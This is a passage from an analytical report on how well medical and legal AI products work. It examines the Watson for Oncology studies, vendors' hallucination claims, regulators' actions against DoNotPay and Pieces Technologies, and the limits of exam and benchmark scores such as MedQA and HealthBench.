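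Some studies also excluded patients Watson could not handle. Somashekhar and colleagues left out several rarer kinds of breast cancer because IBM had not trained the system on them. A Chinese lung cancer study in the meta-analysis, by Liu and colleagues, began with 182 patients, dropped 33 whom Watson did not support and reported 65.8% agreement among the remaining 149. As a share of all 182 patients, agreement was about 54%. Excluding such patients is defensible for judging the advice Watson does give, but a hospital deciding whether to buy it also has to consider the patients it cannot handle.

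### Who ran the studies

STAT found in 2017 that every study of Watson for Oncology except one came from a paying customer, had IBM staff among its authors, or both. All the studies were conference abstracts at that point. Fuller papers followed, often with the same ties. The Indian breast cancer paper had 11 authors, four of them from IBM, including one who had retired. The ASCO Post quotes Somashekhar saying that his hospital had recently adopted the product. Andrew Norden, another of the four from IBM, warned colleagues that such studies were unlikely to produce negative findings. The paper's second review fits that warning, since it covered only the cases where Watson and the doctors had disagreed.

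The two Korean papers list no authors from IBM and still report about 87% agreement when yellow options are included, so IBM's involvement doesn't explain every high figure. But Gil Medical Center was the first hospital in South Korea to introduce Watson, and Uhn Lee, who ran its Watson programme, was an author of the gastric cancer paper. That paper is also unclear about whether the doctors had seen Watson's options before making their final decision. If they had, some of the agreement may be due to doctors following Watson.

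### The Bumrungrad study

The most informative comparison comes from Bumrungrad hospital in Bangkok, although IBM paid for it and IBM staff were among the authors. Suwanvecho and colleagues did not assume that the doctors had been right. They paired the treatment each patient had received for breast, colon, lung or rectal cancer between January 2017 and July 2018 with one of Watson's green options. In 166 of the 313 pairs, the treatments were identical, and the researchers counted these as acceptable without further review. A panel of experienced oncologists judged the other 147 pairs without knowing which treatment came from Watson.

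The panel found both treatments acceptable in 53 pairs. Of these, it preferred Watson's treatment in 18, preferred the hospital's in 14 and had no preference in 21. It rejected only Watson's treatment in 47 pairs, only the hospital's in 19 and both in 28. In total, it rejected Watson's treatment in 75 of the 313 pairs (24%) and the hospital's in 47 (15%).

Suwanvecho and colleagues concluded that the panel favoured the doctors and Watson about equally often. This is true of the 32 pairs where the panel accepted both treatments but preferred one. Including the pairs where it rejected only one treatment, the panel favoured the hospital 61 times and Watson 37 times. Most of the gap came from lung cancer, where the panel rejected only Watson's option in 19 pairs and only the hospital's in four. In breast cancer the two were close, at 18 and 15.

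The panel's notes partly explain these verdicts. For one patient with advanced lung cancer, it rejected Watson's combination of two chemotherapy drugs and bevacizumab because of the cost and the risk of bleeding. For another, aged 70, it preferred Watson's recommendation of the same combination to the hospital's choice of palliative radiation alone. So Watson sometimes caught what the panel considered undertreatment, as its supporters had hoped it would.

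The study's design favoured the doctors in some ways and Watson in others. The panel members worked at Bumrungrad and defined "acceptable" as complying with the hospital's own practice, which favoured their colleagues. The researchers included only cases where Watson's options were available in Thailand, and they left out disagreements where Watson had offered more than one green option. Both choices probably helped Watson. The 166 identical pairs were probably not all acceptable, since the panel rejected both treatments in 28 of the 147 pairs it did see, but this would count equally against both sides.

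By Bumrungrad's standards, its doctors would have done worse if they had replaced their decisions with Watson's. This does not show whether they would have done better with Watson as a second opinion, which is how IBM meant them to use it. Suwanvecho and colleagues say that future studies should compare doctors with and without the system and follow patients' long-term health.

### What agreement cannot show

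Judging Watson by its agreement rate means treating the doctors' decisions as correct. Suppose that each patient has a single best treatment, that the doctors choose it 80% of the time, and that Watson agrees with the doctors 80% of the time. With that same agreement rate, Watson could be right in every case, if it disagreed only where the doctors were wrong, or in as few as 60% of cases, if it repeated all their mistakes and disagreed only where they were right.

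Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. The Hospitalist reported on a study in which ten Chinese oncologists agreed with Watson about half the time on high-risk breast cancer. The researchers, some of whom had ties to IBM, warned that a disagreement does not show which treatment is correct. In some cases the correct treatment is fairly clear. Zhou and colleagues describe a lung cancer patient in China who also had active tuberculosis. Watson recommended standard chemotherapy and radiation, which could have let the tuberculosis spread quickly and kill the patient, so the doctors treated the infection first. In other cases neither Watson nor the doctors were wrong. For example, three of the Korean gastric cancer patients turned down Watson's recommended drug because their insurance did not cover it.

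The best argument for agreement studies is that Watson could stand in for a tumour board at a hospital that has none, a use Somashekhar and colleagues suggest in their conclusion. Software that reproduces most of a good board's decisions may be worth having even if it never improves on them. But Somashekhar's team measured agreement at an Indian hospital with plenty of specialists, where two senior oncology trainees read the records and entered the data. Coiera suspects that the trainees may have done the harder part of the work. A hospital without oncologists, like the one in Mongolia, would not have such trainees.

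### Whether the advice changed decisions

A few researchers looked at what doctors did after seeing Watson's advice. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (2019), McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues showed oncologists at a New Jersey hospital written descriptions of breast cancer patients. The oncologists chose a treatment, saw Watson's options and then chose again. Three of them specialised in breast cancer. The other ten, whom the paper calls novices, specialised in other cancers or in none.

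After seeing Watson's advice, the breast specialists changed 6.4% of their decisions and the non-specialists changed about 39%. The non-specialists chose a green or yellow option 75.5% of the time before seeing the advice and 95.3% afterwards, while the specialists' share fell slightly, from 89.7% to 88.5%. McNamara and colleagues, who included staff of IBM and of Cota, which supplied data for the system, concluded that Watson had improved the non-specialists' decisions.

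The experiment shows that Watson could influence doctors working outside their own field. It does not show that their decisions improved, because it counted a decision as good if Watson rated it acceptable. If Watson's advice had been bad, the non-specialists' score would have risen in the same way, and the rise would have been a sign of over-reliance, which means accepting a system's wrong advice when you would have been right without it.

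In two cases, a non-specialist who followed Watson would have moved away from the treatment that most of the breast specialists chose. For a 77-year-old woman with a small, early tumour, Watson recommended chemotherapy, while two of the three specialists chose hormone treatment. For an 85-year-old with more advanced disease, Watson recommended hormone treatment, while all three specialists chose chemotherapy. Comparing the non-specialists' final choices with the specialists' would have been a better test, though an imperfect one, because one of the three specialists had previously worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering. She chose Watson's green options somewhat more often than the other two, but with so few cases this could be chance.

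Specialists seem to have rarely changed their minds elsewhere too. According to Oehring and colleagues, a study by Xu and colleagues of 1,977 breast cancer cases found that oncologists changed 5% of their decisions after seeing Watson's options. Suwanvecho and colleagues report that in the same study, compliance with guidelines, a better measure than agreement with Watson, rose from 89% to 97%. But changing 5% of decisions cannot raise compliance by eight percentage points in the same cases, so the two figures must come from different sets of cases.

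### Whether patients lived longer

Tian and colleagues followed their 235 gastric cancer patients until January 2019, by which time 70 had died. Patients whose treatment matched Watson's green or yellow options survived for 30.0 months on average, and the others for 16.4 months. After adjustment for cancer stage and two other tumour features, the death rate in the matching group was still about 63% lower (hazard ratio 0.374, 95% confidence interval 0.220 to 0.634). Tian and colleagues took this as support for the safety and effectiveness of using AI.

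The difference is large, but Watson did not cause it. The researchers ran the software after the doctors had chosen the treatments, so it did not affect any patient's care. At most, the study suggests that patients do better on the kinds of treatment Watson recommends, and there are other explanations for that. About 21% of the patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice had stage I or II cancer, compared with 8% of the others. The analysis adjusts for stage, but only in four broad categories. Doctors are also more likely to depart from standard treatment when a patient is unusually ill or has not responded to earlier treatment.

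Tian and colleagues' account of the disagreements is also hard to reconcile with their conclusion. About half of the patients whose treatment did not match Watson's advice received S-1 and oxaliplatin, a combination that Tian and colleagues describe as similarly safe and effective and want IBM to add to Watson's list. If they are right, Watson's failure to offer the combination can hardly explain why those patients died sooner. More likely, the two groups differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

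Random assignment deals with this problem because it makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured. None of the nine studies in Zhou's meta-analysis was randomised. Measuring agreement didn't require it, since Watson and the doctors were advising on the same patients, but finding out whether patients live longer with Watson would require a randomised trial. Such trials are possible for medical AI. In Sweden, Gommers and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support, and published the full results in The Lancet as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists using the AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and had no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less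 common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

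## What companies claim about their products, and what regulators have found

Companies in the United States can sell many legal and medical AI products without first running a randomised trial. IBM sold Watson for Oncology this way. Buyers therefore depend heavily on what the seller tells them, but the promises in advertisements and launch posts are poor evidence of how well the products work. In a few cases, regulators have examined what testing a company did to support its promises.

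### "Hallucination-free" legal research

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. In late 2023 both launched research assistants that combine a language model with retrieval. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations" in its launch announcement for Lexis+ AI. Wellen, one of the company's vice presidents, wrote in the blog post *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations* that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". She added that no AI tool could deliver 100% accuracy and that users should check any citation that came without a link.

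LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" citations was narrower than it sounded, because a link to a document in its database shows that the document exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It responded with a real case, but a different judge had written the opinion. The citation was "hallucination-free" only in the sense that the case existed. Magesh and colleagues also counted false statements and unsupported citations as hallucinations, and found that the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions.

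LexisNexis later reworded the post. The new American version, Wellen's (2024) *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations*, promises that linked citations are "verified and reliable". The British version, Wellen's *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*, promises only that "all results have linked legal citations". The American wording is vaguer than the original but does not clearly promise less, since a reliable citation ought to support the point it is cited for. By August 2025, LexisNexis (2025) was telling lawyers to vet every linked citation before using it in a court filing, which is sound advice but gives them back much of the work that the original slogan seemed to remove.

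At least one lawyer believed the slogan. *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, an article in the online legal research journal LLRX, describes a US case in which a lawyer quoted Wellen's post to explain having trusted Lexis+ AI. The court fined the lawyer $3,500.

Thomson Reuters was less consistent. An executive said in February 2024 that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in its Westlaw assistant. Magesh and colleagues point out that one executive at the company seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another used it for any plausible answer that is completely false. A rate near zero is much easier to reach under the first definition. Casetext, a start-up that Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, had gone further, saying that its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts". In April 2026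 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026).

Not every company overclaimed. LLRX's article on marketing claims found the main sellers more careful than expected, with no general pattern of promising hallucination-free answers and then backing down. Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations, but told lawyers in the same piece to check their sources. Harvey, a legal AI start-up, seems never to have promised error-free output, and it published figures on its own hallucination rate in 2024. However, the article covers only written marketing. Sales staff and trainers may have promised more, and one lawyer who filed invented cases blamed assurances from a seller's training sessions.

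The companies' best argument is that a specialised tool is safer than a general chatbot. Thomson Reuters' *Hallucinations Report 2026* (2026) makes this argument, and Magesh and colleagues found fewer hallucinations in the legal tools than in GPT-4 without retrieval. But a lawyer who knows that a general chatbot invents cases will probably check its citations, and may check less carefully when a trusted legal publisher has promised that its tool's citations are sound.

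### DoNotPay, the "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay sold legal help directly to the public, who are less able than lawyers to spot a bad answer. It charged $36 every two months for a general membership and advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, set out its case in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint*. DoNotPay had promised "ironclad" demand letters, which threaten legal action unless the other side pays, and had offered to help people sue for assault in small claims court. Its website also credited the Los Angeles Times with a quotation praising the company, which a high-school student had written for a section of the newspaper's site where young people post their own work.

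According to the FTC, DoNotPay's product was much cruder than advertised. Someone who wanted to sue over an assault had to describe it in a short phrase. The chatbot then invited further questions or concerns, but gave the same irrelevant reply whatever the person wrote. It produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that a court judgment could be costly. The company also claimed it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, which the FTC said it could not do.

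The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. Its employees had not checked the quality and accuracy of the documents and advice from most of those features, and it had not hired any lawyers to do so. The service used ChatGPT along with older chatbot software, none of which DoNotPay had trained on a complete and current body of American law.

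*In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order*, which the FTC issued in January 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It may still sell its service, but it may not claim that the service works like a human lawyer unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". The FTC defined this as tests or studies that qualified people have conducted objectively, using methods the profession accepts as accurate. One member of the public wanted the order to also require warnings about inaccurate advice. The FTC declined, saying the ban on unsupported claims already addressed the deception it had alleged.

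The DoNotPay case is weaker evidence about language models than its date suggests, because the program turned a short phrase into a standard letter, which is closer to a form than to a modern chatbot. The FTC also published no error rate. But the case does show that a company can sell untested legal help for years. The State Bar of California began investigating DoNotPay in November 2021, and two months later its chief executive promised to stop calling it a robot lawyer, but the phrase was still in its app store listing in November 2023.

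DoNotPay had a real market, because hiring a lawyer to contest a parking ticket usually costs more than the ticket. Even a mediocre letter may be better than none. That is less likely to be true of the divorce settlements and restraining orders that DoNotPay also offered to help with, because a badly drafted document can do lasting harm.

### Pieces Technologies and its hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells hospitals software that drafts summaries of patients' conditions and treatment. In August 2023 it announced that the software had written more than a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%, a figure it guaranteed in its contracts (Pieces Technologies, 2023). It later advertised a rate below 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower.

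Texas investigated Pieces, which settled in September 2024. According to the state's announcement, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), the figures Pieces advertised were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software. Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy properly and to ensure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. But it told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The announcement doesn't include a corrected rate, so it does not show how far off the advertised one was.

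A rate that low is hard to establish. If a fraction *p* of summaries contain a severe error, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen summaries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* is roughly 3/*p* or more. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 summaries against the patients' records and find no severe errors. For a rate below 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000.

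The rate also depends on what the company counts. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had a language model write 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence. They called a statement a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They also recorded omissions, meaning relevant facts that the model had left out. The same notes give very different error rates:

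| What counts as an error | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any hallucination | 191 in 12,999 sentences | 1.47% of sentences |
| Major hallucinations only | 84 in 12,999 sentences | 0.65% of sentences |
| Major hallucinations, counted by note | 84 in 450 notes | up to 19% of notes |
| Major hallucinations and major omissions | 370 in 450 notes | 0.8 per note |

A company could truthfully advertise a major hallucination rate of 0.65%, while a doctor might find a major hallucination in almost one note in five, or fewer if some notes contained several. Omissions matter even more, because there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, and a hallucination rate leaves them out. The totals combine 18 experiments that gave the model different instructions. One set of 25 notes had 25 major hallucinations and another had one, so a company that reports its best version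 will have a much lower rate than one that reports its average.

A product's hallucination rate also depends on which unsupported statements count as errors. Abridge, which sells software for writing clinical notes, gives the example of a conversation that mentions the drug metformin and a blood sugar test but never the word "diabetes". It treats "diabetes" in the note as a reasonable inference. Most doctors would probably agree, but Abridge acknowledges that clinicians can disagree about which inferences are reasonable. When a hospital compares two products' hallucination rates, the difference may reflect different rules for counting errors.

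Pieces also argued that as many as 10% of human records may contain serious factual errors. Asgari and colleagues cite research in which notes written by people had at least one error and four omissions on average. This is a fair defence of the technology, since a hospital has to choose between the software and its existing notes. But it does not justify advertising an inaccurate rate, because the hospital needs the right figure to choose.

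### ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where users can connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI suggested using it to understand test results, prepare for appointments, plan diet and exercise, and compare insurance options, but said it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and should support medical care without replacing it. At launch, OpenAI offered it to a small group of users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

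This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. OpenAI wrote that doctors had helped shape how urgently the model encourages people to see a clinician. If someone describes chest pain and gets a calm answer, they will reasonably conclude that they are probably not having a heart attack, so the answer partly serves as a diagnosis regardless of what OpenAI intended.

OpenAI says that more than 260 doctors who had practised in 60 countries gave feedback on the model's answers over 600,000 times in two years. That is many more doctors than trained Watson for Oncology. OpenAI also evaluated the model with HealthBench, a benchmark that scores answers against criteria written by doctors. But its launch post reported no trial of what patients do after reading the answers.

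The argument for ChatGPT Health is that people already ask ChatGPT about their health. A version with access to their test results and medication may well serve them better than one without it. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, presented the product as a response to poor access to care, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a ‘Dedicated Space’ for Medical Questions*. However, people without a doctor are the least likely to have one check the answers, and OpenAI assumes in its stated purpose for the product that a clinician is involved.

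### The small print

In 2025, OpenAI clarified what people should not use ChatGPT for, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health to Bring AI Into Everyday Medical Conversations*. Its usage policies of October 2025 prohibit the use of its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. OpenAI said at the time that this restriction was not new and that ChatGPT would still help people understand legal and health information. Anthropic's usage policy, revised the same year, classes legal and medical uses as high-risk. A business that uses Claude to give consumers such advice must have a qualified professional review it first and must disclose that it is using AI.

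These rules make most sense for businesses that build products on the models. They are harder to apply when someone asks a chatbot whether a landlord can keep a deposit and includes the details of the lease, because that person wants advice on a particular case and the chatbot will usually try to help.

Few users read a usage policy, so a warning is more likely to reach them if it appears in the answer. *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that the share of language models' answers to medical questions with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. Developers have a reasonable case for dropping disclaimers, because people soon stop noticing a warning attached to every answer, and the models also improved over those years. But the companies kept the warnings in their terms of use, where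 they protect the company more than the user.

### What a company has to prove before it sells

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) determines by looking at the company's own statements. The words "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" therefore serve a legal purpose as well as warning users. In January 2026 the FDA issued revised guidance on software that supports clinical decisions and on wellness products. Under its wellness policy, it does not intend to apply device rules to low-risk products that only encourage a healthy lifestyle. Software that explains a cholesterol result might fit that description, but software that advises someone whether to go to hospital fits it much less well.

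Software for doctors has a different exemption, under the 21st Century Cures Act. It can avoid regulation as a device if, among other conditions, it does not analyse medical images and lets the doctor independently review the basis for its recommendations. In its 2026 guidance, the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate. Requiring that doctors can review the basis is a sensible safeguard, but a list of sources may not meet that requirement in substance. Watson for Oncology attached articles to its advice, but the advice was not based on them.

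Even when the FDA regulates a product as a device, the company often has to show only that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The evidence for this can be much weaker than a trial showing that patients do better.

Legal software has no equivalent of the FDA, but states can act against anyone who practises law without a licence, as California's bar did when it sent DoNotPay a cease-and-desist notice in 2023. Some states have begun to take a similar approach to medical chatbots. Since August 2025 Illinois has barred companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, though licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice, but it does not require the advice to be accurate.

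## Examination and benchmark scores

When a company has no trial of its medical or legal model, it usually cites the model's score on an examination or a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Scores are easy to produce and compare. But the best models now do so well on some older tests that their scores barely differ, and even a perfect score doesn't show how good a model's advice would be.

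### How a score is made

A question in the style of the US medical licensing examination might describe a two-week-old boy who has slight swelling under both nipples but is feeding well and has no fever or redness. The examinee has to choose the best next step from a hormone test, an ultrasound scan, antibiotics and reassurance. The correct choice is reassurance, because the mother's hormones cause the swelling and it goes away by itself.

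A bar examination question might describe a woman who offers in a signed letter to sell her house for $300,000 and promises to keep the offer open until Friday. On Wednesday she tells the buyer she has changed her mind, and on Thursday the buyer accepts anyway. The examinee has to say whether there is a contract. There is none, because a promise to keep an offer open is generally binding only if the other side gave something in return. A tempting wrong option is that the signed letter made the promise binding, but that rule applies to merchants selling goods.

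To score a model, researchers send it each question with the answer options. A program then compares the model's choices with the answers the test treats as correct, and the score is the share that match. MedQA, a standard set of US medical licensing questions, works this way.

The bar question also shows how an exam differs from advice. The examinee needs only the general rule, but a lawyer would first ask where the house is. A New York statute can make a signed promise of this kind binding even if the buyer paid nothing for it, so a correct exam answer could be wrong for a client there.

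### From a pass to a perfect score

Early language models struggled to pass professional exams. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 answered about 60% of MedQA questions correctly, roughly a passing score. In 2011, IBM's general counsel predicted that Watson's technology would do well on a bar exam. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. GPT-3.5 had scored in about the bottom 10%.

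The comparison overstated GPT-4's standing, because it seems to have relied on people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it once. GPT-4 still passed, but Eric Martínez, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later put it at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and about the 48th among those who passed.

Medical scores have since risen close to the maximum. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four leading models of 2025 on 793 questions from the Japanese licensing examination, and they scored between 95.6% and 97.2%. Models that anyone can download score nearly as high. *OpenMedEval* tested 172 of them, and DeepSeek-R1-70B scored up to 97% on US licensing questions, though it averaged 81.8% across all 93 sets of medical questions. In September 2026, the Darwin model from OpenEvidence, which offers AI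 models free to American clinicians, scored 100% on MedQA, according to Bruce (2026) in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*.

A perfect score is slightly odd, because a set of more than a thousand questions probably includes a few with wrong or debatable reference answers, and a model that scores 100% has matched those too. Still, the scores show that lack of knowledge no longer holds the best models back on questions with a settled textbook answer. Watson for Oncology, by contrast, could advise only on the cancers its trainers had covered.

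### HealthBench and its successors

A multiple-choice score does not measure whether a model explains its answer clearly or notices that the user has left something out. In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench to measure more of these skills. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes it as 5,000 health conversations, developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The model being tested writes the next reply in each conversation. Physicians wrote the criteria for a good reply, each worth a number of points, with negative points for harmful content. Another language model decides which criteria the reply meets, and it makes some errors.

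Suppose a user describes chest pain that spreads to the arm. The criteria might give 10 points for advising an emergency call, 6 for listing warning signs and 4 for plain language, and subtract 8 for suggesting that the user wait until morning. A plainly worded reply that advises the call but lists no warning signs gets 14 of 20 points, or 70%. A plainly worded reply that lists the warning signs but doesn't advise the call gets 50%, although that omission could kill the user. An average over 5,000 conversations does not show which criteria a model fails. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that the models of 2025 were still unreliable in emergencies and at seeking missing context.

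GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% on HealthBench in March 2026, according to Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench (All Set)* (2026), an online listing of results. By November, the benchmark had largely stopped distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones. In *InclusionMed*, Nie, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on it, from GPT-6 Astra to the much weaker Grok 4.3, and the standard deviation of their scores was at most 4 points. On three tests of medical knowledge, at least three of the eight models scored 85% or more.

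These results fit OpenAI's claim in June that its free default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, performed comparably to its frontier models on the company's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). That may well be true, but those evaluations may have included HealthBench, on which most models score about the same.

OpenAI has also released a harder test, HealthBench Professional, with 525 requests from clinicians. It chose them from 15,079 candidates, favouring cases on which its recent models had done poorly, and about a third of the final set came from physicians deliberately trying to make a model fail. Physicians also wrote answers, with unlimited time, web access and cases matched to their specialty. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* (2026) gives 59% for ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of ChatGPT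 for medical staff, and 48.1% for GPT-5.4 on its own, and ranks the physicians' answers below both. This is a fairer comparison than most, because the physicians could look things up. But the scoring system rewards covering many separate points, which a language model does more readily than a busy doctor.

The software company Vellum reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% at its launch in September on a test built by OpenAI, which also made Astra, against 56.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Because OpenAI built both the test and the winning model, a check by others is useful, and Nie and colleagues also found Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 in most categories. All ten models they examined closely did worse at planning treatment (median score 53.0) than at diagnosis (59.1). IBM had sold Watson for Oncology as a tool for planning treatment.

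| Test | What earns the score | Model and date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Choosing the reference answer | OpenEvidence Darwin, September 2026 | 100% |
| HealthBench | Meeting physicians' criteria | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 58.6% |
| HealthBench Professional | Meeting physicians' criteria on harder requests | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 63.4% |
| PhysicianBench | Completing every step of a task | Claude Fable 5.1, November 2026 | 62% |

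PhysicianBench, the last test in the table, tests models in a simulated medical record system, where they look up results, enter orders and write notes. A model passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint in it. The figures from Nie and colleagues imply that the ten models failed about 14% of checkpoints but about half of the cases. They failed least often at finding data and most often at carrying out actions such as entering orders, which a model can get wrong even when it has the relevant medical knowledge.

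Nie and colleagues collected 388 medical benchmarks, kept four and added one of their own. None of the five mainly concerns help for patients or the public. Of the tasks whose country could be identified, 94% were from the United States. Watson for Oncology had problems abroad because treatment differs between countries, and these scores cannot show whether language models adapt better.

A comparable benchmark for legal work is GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall. GDPx has 206 tasks across 11 domains, including law, so the average domain has fewer than 19. GPT-6.2 Astra also did badly at software engineering, so its overall lead is weak evidence of how well it does legal work.

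### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft reported in 2025 that its diagnostic system was right four times as often as physicians. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into diagnostic exercises. The physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case report reveals findings only on request, and invents a plausible result for any test the report does not include. Another language model grades the diagnosis against the published one.

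Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a single language model play a panel of five doctors with different jobs. One argues against the leading diagnosis, and another looks for cheaper tests. Using OpenAI's o3 model, the system got 80% of cases right, or 85.5% in its most accurate setting. The physicians averaged 20%, and the best of them got 41%. Most of the system's accuracy came from o3, which got 78.6% without the panel. The panel mainly cut the estimated cost of tests and visits, from $7,850 per case to about $2,400, compared with $2,963 for the physicians.

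The 21 physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, but all were generalists, 17 of them in primary care. Microsoft reasonably barred them from using search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, because they might otherwise have found the published cases. In normal practice, though, a doctor with a baffling patient looks things up, asks colleagues and refers the patient to a specialist. The hospitals that made the diagnoses in the journal had done all of this, so doctors working as a team could solve the cases.

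None of the patients in the test cases was healthy or had a harmless condition, so a system that suspected a rare disease in everyone would not have been penalized. In ordinary practice, such a system would send many people for needless tests. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives and do not know whether the result extends to everyday conditions. They did show that a language model can beat a generalist working alone on very hard cases, which is impressive, but most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom do not have such a case.

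### Questions seen in training

A model's high score may not carry over to advice, partly because its training data may include the test. MedQA's questions and answers have been public for years, and developers train models on much of the public internet. A model could then reproduce a published answer without being able to work out the right one for a patient whose case is slightly different.

Nori and colleagues tested for memorization by holding back their 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the other 248, so memorization does not explain its score. This is good evidence for one set of cases, but it does not apply to MedQA, a fixed set of questions that newer models are more likely to have been trained on.

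Keeping a test private is another defence, though an imperfect one. Nie and colleagues wrote a private test of 312 diagnostic cases, but they adapted the cases from reports in the same journal, so a model may have already read the originals.

### Hints in the answer options

A multiple-choice question helps the model by including the right answer among a few options. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) removed this help by replacing the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. A model that had worked out the original answer should have chosen the new option, because the original was no longer listed.

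All six models scored lower. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.7% to 83.8%, OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.7%. Bedi and colleagues took this as a sign that models rely on familiar patterns in the answers more than on reasoning.

Part of the drop may simply reflect a harder test, since ruling out every option is more difficult than recognising a good one, and examinees may also hesitate to choose "none of the other answers". The study had no human comparison group, so it is unclear how far doctors' scores would have fallen. The scores of the two models built to reason before answering fell least, and current models have moved further in that direction. But the experiment does resemble some real requests for advice, such as asking whether a rash is eczema or ringworm when it may be neither.

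### Information supplied in advance

An exam question contains the facts needed to answer it and few others. Someone asking for advice may not know which facts matter, so a good adviser has to ask about them. In one of Microsoft's cases, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Used on its own, o3 gave a reaction to antibiotics as a likely cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. A question from MAI-DxO about swallowing hand sanitiser, followed by a confirming blood test, led to the right diagnosis for $795. If the case summary had mentioned the sanitiser, as an exam question would, o3 might well have got the diagnosis right too.

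Models are still weak at asking for information. When Nie and colleagues sorted the HealthBench Professional criteria into eight types, gathering and clarifying information had the lowest median pass rate, at 66.1%, and seven of the ten models did worst on it. Even Microsoft's exercise was easier than a real consultation, because the model playing the patient gave accurate answers in clinical language. Performance has dropped by a large margin in trials with members of the public.

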